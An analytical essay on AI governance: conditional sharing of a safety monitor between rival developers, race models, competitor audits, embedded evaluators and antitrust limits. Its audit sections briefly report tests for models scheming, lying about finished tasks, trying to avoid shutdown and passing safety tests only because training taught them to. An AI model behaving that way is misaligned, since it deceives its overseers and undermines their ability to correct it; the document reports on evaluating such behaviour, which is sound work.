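If B gains less than 4 from speed, the condition makes no difference, because B would go slowly anyway. Between 4 and 10, the condition makes the risk 4 percentage points lower than a gift would. Above 10, B would rather go fast without a monitor than slowly with one, so the risk stays at 12 per cent if A insists on the condition, whereas a gift would cut it to 6 per cent. If A doesn't know how much B gains from speed, it should insist only if it thinks B's gain is more than one and a half times as likely to be between 4 and 10 as above 10.

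A can also make a good condition fail by adding demands to it. With *g* at 5, B is better off by 2 if it accepts the plain condition than if it refuses. If A also demands that B adopt A's reporting rules and delay an unrelated product, and these demands leave B worse off by more than 2, B will refuse and the risk will be 4 per cent instead of 2. With *g* at 9, B will refuse if the extra demands leave it worse off by more than 1, and the risk will be 12 per cent. A therefore has the least room to add demands when a developer is most tempted by speed.

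If A can't check the promise, B will take the monitor and go fast. With *g* at 5, B gains 1 by cheating, so it keeps the promise only if the expected penalty is more than 1. If A catches cheating half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2. Losing the monitor could be a large enough penalty. If A hosts the monitor and can switch it off before a cheating B has gained anything, B would be 3 worse off than if it had got away with cheating, so A would have to catch it more than a third of the time. With *g* at 9, A would have to catch it more than five-sixths of the time.

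The example leaves out B's rivals, but the value of speed depends on them. A promise that suits B when *g* is 5 may become unacceptable if a competitor speeds up and *g* rises to 11.

### How much of a safety gain do developers give back?

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and four co-authors built a model of how competing companies respond to better safety methods. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an online version. In the model, each company trades off how capable its AI system is against how safe it is. A shared safety breakthrough lets every company make its system safer without making it less capable. But a company can also use the breakthrough to build a riskier, more capable system, and it has a strong reason to if its rivals might do the same. Competition can then eliminate the safety benefit completely, whereas seat belts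 and cycle helmets usually keep part of their benefit when people respond by taking more risks.

Sharing without conditions works best with companies that hardly care about safety. They already push performance as far as is practical, so they can't respond to a safety improvement by going faster, and the improvement always reduces risk. Moderately careful companies have held back some performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to use it. In the illustration, likewise, the gift halves the risk from B if B was already going fast, but makes B speed up if it was going slowly. A might therefore do better to give its monitor to the most reckless developers and set conditions for the fairly careful ones. That would look unfair, and developers might behave recklessly to qualify for the gift.

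A free tool is unlikely to make matters worse overall. Modeling Cooperation describes that outcome as an edge case that needs two restrictive assumptions, one about how the improvement works at different levels of performance and the other about how the competition picks a winner. The illustration exaggerates the danger because B has only two speeds, whereas a real company could speed up a little and keep some of the safety gain.

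In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of a gain remains. In the model, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions for the sake of argument, so the proportions in the results are more informative than the absolute levels.

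In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. The labs respond similarly when each is forced to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, up from 5. They put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is still 53.6 per cent.

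On these figures, a free monitor is well worth giving because most of the benefit survives. Limiting the speed of development would reduce risk far more. If all three labs had to use the same research share, and they chose it to maximise their joint profits, the race would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. A's most valuable condition would therefore limit how fast B develops its models, but this is a broad adoption condition, the kind that is hardest to justify to B.

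A monitor would also have to be worth enough to B to make up for a lower chance of winning. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only for a cut in risk 33 times as large as the labs would require if they decided together. About nine-tenths of this reluctance comes from the contest for the prize.

Even if B agreed to slow down, a third developer might not. Gan finds that when only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If the prize is smaller, rivals may speed up in response. A deal between A and B could therefore achieve much less than its terms suggest unless the other leading developers accept similar terms.

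Unconditional sharing can also slow a race, but only if the labs share something other than safety tools. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real publication comes late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. Sharing A's monitor wouldn't have this effect, because two labs with the same monitor can still race to build the better model.

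### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

None of these models includes a supplier that can refuse to share. Neither does *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which instead covers influencing developers through the price of computing power. Of the models in this section, only the one in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) has one side share something on condition that the other changes its behaviour. That paper is a preliminary draft on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

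The players are two states, one ahead of the other in AI. The game has many rounds, and each goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which is costly and may or may not produce a discovery. Discoveries pay off in every later round, and pay more while the other side lacks them.
2. Research can also cause an accident that hurts both states.
3. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. The state that finds it first gains in every later round, and the other loses.
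4. The leader can share as many of its extra discoveries as it likes. The laggard can use these without causing accidents, since the leader has already tested them.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops all research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the bargain ends for good and each state again decides for itself whether to race.

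Whether both sides accept depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. If losing the race became much less damaging, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would have so little to fear that it would never offer.

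The middle range doesn't always matter. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without a bargain, and if they are worth too much, no gap leads to a bargain. A leader that fears the laggard's accidents enough will share even if the laggard is far behind. A may have this much to fear if one disaster at B would turn the public against every AI developer.

The leader keeps sharing partly because the laggard, B, could resume the race, and the shared discoveries keep B close enough for that threat to matter. Paying the laggard to stay out works less well in some cases, because the gap widens while the payments continue, until the leader has nothing to fear and stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will never agree to stop racing. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

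This suggests a problem with hosted tools. If B relies on a monitor on A's servers and dismisses its own monitoring team, it is in much the same position as a state that depends on payments. Each year B becomes less able to leave the arrangement, and A has less reason to keep the terms attractive. If A gave B a copy of the monitor instead, B would be better able to manage without A. A could still set terms for the next version, which is also how the leader in the model keeps its influence.

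The two researchers also examine what happens if the sides can't check on each other. A laggard might do research in secret while it collects the leader's discoveries. Under some parameter values, the laggard gains from this, and a leader that expects it won't agree to the deal. Under others, the laggard is better off not doing secret research, even though the leader can't observe it directly. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, the laggard would bear the cost of research for years for a small chance of winning, and an accident could reveal the secret work.

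If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't tell whether it is sharing as agreed. The solution is a timetable that requires the leader to hand over one discovery every so many rounds. This works for some parameter values, but the bargain can collapse even without cheating if an unlucky run leaves the leader with nothing to hand over. B could use the same idea, since it can easily check whether A has delivered a new version of the monitor every six months, but not whether A has shared "all relevant improvements".

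The model differs greatly from A and B in other respects. Instead of a safety tool, the leader shares knowledge that makes the laggard's AI more capable. The laggard has to give up research altogether, which is far more than any current arrangement requires. Neither state can choose to develop more carefully, though Stafford and Trager note that a deal keeping one side out of the race would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. They measure only what the two states gain, so a bargain that suits both could still be bad for everyone else. Their historical example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also involves governments backed by inspectors and sanctions.

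They end with an idea that none of these studies has modelled. Rivals may not believe a threat to make the world less safe when it comes from someone who cares about safety, as with A's threat to switch off the monitor. But an altruistic outsider could promise to help whichever competitor is safest. If the competitors believed the promise, they might all be careful, and the outsider might never have to help. A could similarly offer B's more careful competitor early access to its next tool, which would put pressure on B without removing any protection B already had.

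### When rivals slow down without a bargain

Companies may also hold back because they themselves fear a disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government or contract forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed *s* that neither firm controls. As long as the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. The researchers sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three regions:

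- Below (1 − *s*)(α − β), the firms race. They can't sustain a pact to stay at the threshold, because either would profit by breaking it.
- Between that value and (1 − *s*)α, either outcome is stable. If both firms expect restraint, they stay at the threshold, which the researchers call pacing. If both expect a race, they race.
- Above (1 − *s*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the race going. A condition on sharing might help most here, because it could give each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other. The model doesn't test this, because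 its firms have nothing to share and no one sets terms.

The formulas also imply that different safety tools can have opposite effects. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *s* is 0.5, so that the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9 whenever a firm is above the threshold, pacing is possible. If both firms then get a tool that halves the hazard to 0.45, which is below the lower boundary, they will race. Pacing is no longer possible, even though the tool makes each risky step less dangerous. Suppose instead that the hazard stays at 0.9 but better safety research raises *s* to 0.8. The boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and all-out racing is no longer stable, because waiting is more attractive when the firms don't have to wait as long.

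A's monitor probably lowers the hazard by catching agents that misbehave, and also helps people learn how such agents fail, which may raise the threshold faster. On this argument, A has more reason to attach conditions to the monitor than to the lessons learned from it, and could publish those lessons even if it sets terms for using the monitor.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because if a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival won't close. Pacing fails in the lowest region however quickly the firms learn of each other's progress, and survives in the highest region however long they take to find out. Between these regions, it generally survives only if the delay is short enough, so outside checks, such as embedded evaluators, would help most there.

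An earlier model also has a middle range in which rules are useful, although its developers copy whoever is doing well and don't reason about the future. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, each developer is either safe or unsafe, and unsafe developers move faster. In a short race where unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves everyone worse off when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, safe behaviour spreads on its own. Unsafe behaviour is much less common when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. The researchers therefore suggest that rules aimed at a well-chosen minority could influence the rest. By the same reasoning, A might achieve more by reaching terms with one developer that many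 others watch than with several that nobody watches.

### When only one side has to meet the standard

A safety standard for one company can make a product less safe if it lets another company do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

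Suppose that with no regulation, the first company brings the product to a safety level of 1 and the specialist raises it to 3. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach 2.7, which is below the level the product already reaches. The first company now knows that the specialist must reach 2.7 whatever the first company does, so it can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to do all the work. The product ends up at 2.7 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, but they follow from the costs and revenues in the simplest version of the model if the two companies' shares of the revenue stay fixed.

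Laufer and colleagues find the effect in a wide range of cases. It occurs only when the standard is weak, because a standard well above 3 would force the product to become safer or drive the specialist out of the market. In one of their own examples, with three specialists, setting a minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the first company prevents this. Well-chosen standards for both the first company and the specialist can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

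The model covers a regulator and a supply chain, so it doesn't show what happens when one rival sets terms for another, but it does apply to one part of A's relationship with B. If A supplies the monitor and the contract makes B responsible for keeping incidents below a fixed number, A can neglect the monitor and let B's staff make up for it. A minimum standard for the monitor itself, such as the share of planted attacks it must detect, would remove that incentive.

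### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, each player chose to develop either safely, which moved them forward one step, or unsafely, which moved them forward one and a half.

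| Choices in a round | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 | 1 |
| First safe, second unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had been unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

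Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task were not more likely to act unsafely. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their later findings are less certain than a successful prediction would have been.

The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the race was level and a participant had just been safe, the odds that they would next be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just been unsafe rather than safe. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the probability of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 per cent. The effect was statistically strong throughout the main analysis, but in the preregistered analysis it was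 smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

The finding in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, as in a rise from 50 to about 57 per cent. This was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out people's first choices (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had been unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with people who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations, people who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, though that could be chance. This may be partly because people got ahead by being unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

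The rules may also have encouraged people who were behind to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose had little to fear from being unsafe. A real developer that is behind can still cause a disaster and suffer from it. Theory doesn't always predict that laggards will be reckless, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

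The experiment also provides some evidence on risk compensation, though the researchers didn't design it to test this. Participants acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. The average probability that a winner would suffer a setback was therefore roughly 33 per cent in the first group and 6 per cent in the second. If a free tool had caused this reduction in risk, participants' less safe behaviour would have offset very little of it, far less than the labs' behaviour does in Gan's model. But the researchers added the low-risk group months later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

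Players in the experiment couldn't share a tool or make a binding promise, and members of the public playing for a few pounds may not behave like the managers of an AI company. A more direct test would give the leading player a tool that halves the other player's risk. Some leading players would have to give it away, some could demand safe play in return, and some couldn't share it at all. Researchers could compare how often each arrangement led to a setback, including in the pairs where the offer failed.

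Until someone runs such a test, the experiment supports two modest pieces of advice for A. First, A should prefer terms that delay B only a little, such as a requirement to act on serious warnings, unless the danger calls for a longer delay. A condition that slows B when B is already behind gives it more reason to refuse or cheat. Second, if A wants B to slow down, A should slow down too, where B can see it. In the main analysis, people responded more clearly to their rival's last move than to their position in the race, so B may keep racing if A does.

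## Audits between competitors

An audit is more intrusive than supplying a monitor, which requires A to learn almost nothing about B. A's staff would have to examine B's models, logs and perhaps its training methods, and they would still remember what they had seen when they returned to their own jobs. An engineer who discovered that B had a cheaper way to train agents would have to keep quiet about it in every planning meeting at A.

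A's verdict can also hurt B. If A announces in the week of B's product launch that B's agents deceive their users, B will lose customers to A even if the finding later turns out to be wrong. A might instead be too lenient if B is due to audit it next, since B could retaliate for a harsh report. The two companies could then drift into passing each other every year. A will also tend to choose audit criteria that reward the kind of safety it is good at.

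### From scope to remedy

Suppose developer A offers to audit developer B's agents. They first have to agree on which models A will examine, at what stage, and against what criteria. A can easily build its own standards into the criteria. If A has a person review every warning within an hour, it may require the same of B, although B's slower system might catch just as much.

A narrow scope protects B's secrets but misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from demand for deeper access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. This timing is difficult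 for rivals because an audit would be most useful before release, when B has the most to hide.

B controls access and can use it to steer the audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with METR, one of the four organisations in its pilot of embedded evaluators, lets METR set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access the two have agreed. A, as the supplier, could also use access to its own advantage by insisting that B record its agents' activity in A's format so that A's auditors can read it. B would then be rebuilding its systems around A's tools before the audit began.

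After A writes up its findings, B should be able to correct mistakes before anyone else reads them. B's right of reply needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because otherwise B could block the report by continuing to reply.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a useful model for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts weaken its report. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Two competitors would need at least one more rule, barring the auditor from using its findings in its own marketing.

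The last stage of an audit is remedy, when the auditor, A, has the most power over the audited developer, B. B now has a failure on record and needs to pass a retest. If only A can run the retest, A can demand that B adopt A's training methods or A's whole safety policy. A fair contract would require A to name the flaw, let B decide how to fix it, and have a third party run the retest.

### The exchange of August 2025

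In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

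| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Prompts that try to extract it from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Getting facts right | Questions about people and other facts, without web search | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
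| Scheming, such as lying about a finished task | 13 simulated jobs, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; there was almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic tested for behaviors such as helping with misuse, flattering users, and trying to avoid shutdown. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating more with harmful requests.

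These models are now obsolete, and the exchange didn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had already launched when the results came out. But the exchange still shows how rivals audit each other. Each company published results in which the other's model beat its own, so neither was just using the tests as advertising. They also agreed on some findings, which makes those findings more convincing than if only one company had announced them. For example, VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both found reasoning models such as o3 resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

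OpenAI's report also contains good evidence that results depend on the criteria used. On the questions about people, the Claude models made very few errors because they often refused to answer, while o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more wrong ones. A tester who mainly wants to avoid errors would prefer Claude, and one who wants useful answers might prefer o3. In the jailbreak test, the automatic grader tended to mark a polite change of subject as a failure, more often for the Claude models. OpenAI's staff found these grading errors by reading the answers, and disclosed them. A less scrupulous competitor could have published the raw scores, and Anthropic would have had trouble proving them wrong without the transcripts.

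Other choices disadvantaged OpenAI's models. OpenAI's staff had designed almost all the scheming tests to expose failures in the company's own smaller reasoning models. In a test where the model acts as a maths tutor and must not give away answers, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude doesn't support. When that type of instruction was included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Because of choices like these, OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

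The exchange resembled a reciprocity condition, with each company giving test results in return for the other's. OpenAI recommended that future work focus particularly on how Claude models handle facts, but it described no duty on either company to fix a flaw, undergo a retest or adopt the other's safety policy. The lack of such duties probably made the exchange easier to agree on, but each company remained free to ignore the other's findings.

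### When a safety test is also market research

On 1 August 2025, before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude over a separate matter. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to develop competing products (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*).

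OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and helped to improve safety. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a statement to WIRED in which Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The cut-off affected a different OpenAI team from the one that had taken part in the exchange, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, and the joint results appeared as planned.

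Anthropic's exception is hard to apply because the same test can serve both safety work and product development. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse, and had used the results to adjust its models. Making a model safer in response to a rival's better answers is desirable, but it also improves a competing product. As long as the company being tested decides which tests count as safety work, it can shut out a tester whose findings it dislikes.

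A and B could reduce this risk by setting up a separate testing account. The contract would list what the tester may do with it, and an arbitrator would decide any claim of misuse before B could close the account. B could still suspend the tester's ordinary commercial access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 both companies gave outside organisations deeper access than they had given each other. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

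Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions.

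Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and its idea of independence includes holding no equity in the developer they evaluate. Payment by the developer is harder to reconcile with independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and that, when announcing the arrangement, it said pooled or government money would be better.

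METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private report could have made that correction, though the public still had to take much of the evidence on trust.

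Critics doubt that this amounts to control. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI.

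The critical reviews partly answer this, since friends trying to protect Anthropic probably wouldn't have published them. They don't answer the objection about authority. METR can publicly call a report unconvincing, but it can't stop a training run, and Anthropic could end the arrangement next year. Ending it would look bad, which gives Anthropic some reason to continue, but it could more quietly give future work to its least demanding evaluator.

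OpenAI's pilot is more limited. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and METR will start with a single training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Goodfire, another of the four, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than an audit.

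### One auditor for several developers

An auditor is harder to dismiss quietly if a company's competitors use it too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes several ways for developers to stop work together when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. In one version, a single auditor tests all participating developers' models. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the auditor notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they understand the problem and have adequate precautions in place. Each developer's contract would have to allow the auditor to warn the others.

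If competing companies shared an auditor, one company would learn that another's model had failed without seeing the other company's code. The auditor could also give every company the same test and notice if one was falling behind. But it would know every company's secrets, so a single leak or bad hire could harm all of them.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the auditor wrongly fails 2 per cent of safe models. Even if every model is safe, the probability of at least one unnecessary pause is about 33 per cent. Raising the threshold for failure would make such mistakes rarer, but the auditor would then miss more dangerous models. Alaga and Schuett recognise this trade-off and leave the threshold open. Whoever sets it would have more influence over the industry than the auditor's staff, so a supplier that set the threshold could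 impose its standards on every competitor.

METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it partly a shared auditor. To fill that role completely, it would also need the right to warn each company about the other's failures, and both companies would need to agree on what they would do next.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require them. If B falls under such a law, it no longer needs A's permission or goodwill to get an audit, and A can ask to see the result instead of sending its own staff.

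A developer can keep a good deal of control over an audit even when the law requires one. If B may choose its auditor and replace it every year, auditors will compete to be easy to work with. A state can prevent this by assigning auditors, or by requiring B to keep one for several years and explain any dismissal publicly. The audit criteria matter just as much, because a law that let auditors judge B only against B's own policy would have the same weakness as the White House Accord.

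| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who pays | Can the developer refuse or change auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic | The evaluators, using their own judgement and the developer's commitments | Anthropic pays Accenture | Both, since the commitment is voluntary |
| Shared auditor (a proposal) | The participants and the auditor, by agreement | Not settled | It can leave, but the others will know |
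| Audit required by law | Lawmakers or a regulator, unless they leave it to the developer's own policy | Usually the developer, unless the law creates a levy | It can't refuse; whether it can change auditor depends on the rules for appointment |

All of these need competent auditors, and the field has no agreed way to recognise one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass. An auditor who certifies B today is therefore giving an opinion that another expert might dispute. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that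 people can debate it and work out what the standards should be.

An accrediting body could start by testing auditors' skill, perhaps by planting ten known flaws in a test model and counting how many each candidate finds. It could also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer, and bar the auditor's staff from joining that developer for a year after an audit. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic. Its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If SAFA takes on accreditation, its three founders should not decide which auditors may examine them.

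### Is a competitor's expertise worth the conflict?

The best argument for letting one developer audit another is that few other outsiders know as much about how advanced models fail. OpenAI said it valued Anthropic's tests because they put its models into situations outside its usual work, such as ones involving whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI's own staff knew enough about automatic graders to distrust scores that favoured their company.

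In a survey of experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 98 per cent of the 51 respondents agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, but there was little support for having developers scrutinise one another.

An invented example shows how much better A would have to be than an independent auditor. Suppose B's agents have ten serious flaws. With full access, A would find eight and the independent auditor six. If A holds back a quarter of its findings because B will audit it next, the public hears about six whichever of them does the audit. But B wouldn't give A full access. If A had to work through B's public interface and found only five flaws, the public would hear about fewer than four. The independent auditor would report more, even with less skilled staff, because B could give them more access.

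A developer can contribute its expertise to a competitor's audit without judging the competitor. OpenAI designed its scheming tests with Apollo, which shows that a developer and an outside evaluator can pool what they know. A developer could give such tests to an independent auditor, explain how to read the results, and leave the verdict to the auditor. Nuclear plant operators do review one another's plants, but an industry body organises the reviews.

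Direct testing between competitors makes most sense for models already on sale. The tester needs no secrets, other people can repeat the tests, and a biased report is fairly easy to expose. Direct testing makes much less sense if company B must pass company A's audit to keep using A's safety monitor. B could lose that protection because of a test that A designed, ran and graded, and A would gain customers if B failed. A could still reasonably ask B for an audit, but B should be free to choose any accredited auditor that neither company controls.

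## What competition law allows a supplier to demand

A's terms may be unlawful even if B is happy to accept them, because competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) also protects customers and other companies outside the contract. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Customers and competitors who prove a loss from a violation can recover three times the amount.

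Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market. A promise to stay out of hospital software in return for a monitor would probably count as dividing a market.

The law gives A much more freedom to set its terms alone than to agree on them with other developers. But A and B also compete, so section 1 applies to their contract once B signs, even if A set all the terms.

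### When A sets the terms alone

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm complained that Verizon gave poor service to rivals that federal law entitled to use its local telephone network. The firm was a customer of one of those rivals. The Supreme Court held that the firm had no claim under the Sherman Act, because even a monopolist may usually choose whom to deal with. Writing for the Court, Justice Scalia reasoned that forced sharing discourages companies from building valuable things, that courts are bad at setting terms of supply, and that making competitors negotiate could help them collude.

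American competition law will therefore rarely require A to share its monitor, however badly B needs it. The Court also said that charging a monopoly price isn't unlawful in itself, so a condition can be legal even if it fails the moral test of proportionate cost.

Ending an arrangement that already works is riskier. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell its rival lift tickets at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had apparently given up sales to hurt a smaller competitor. *Trinko* puts that case at or near the limit of liability. A would come close to that limit if it cut B off from a hosted monitor and refused B's offer to pay the normal price, while still supplying everyone else. Cutting B off would be much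 safer if B had leaked the monitor.

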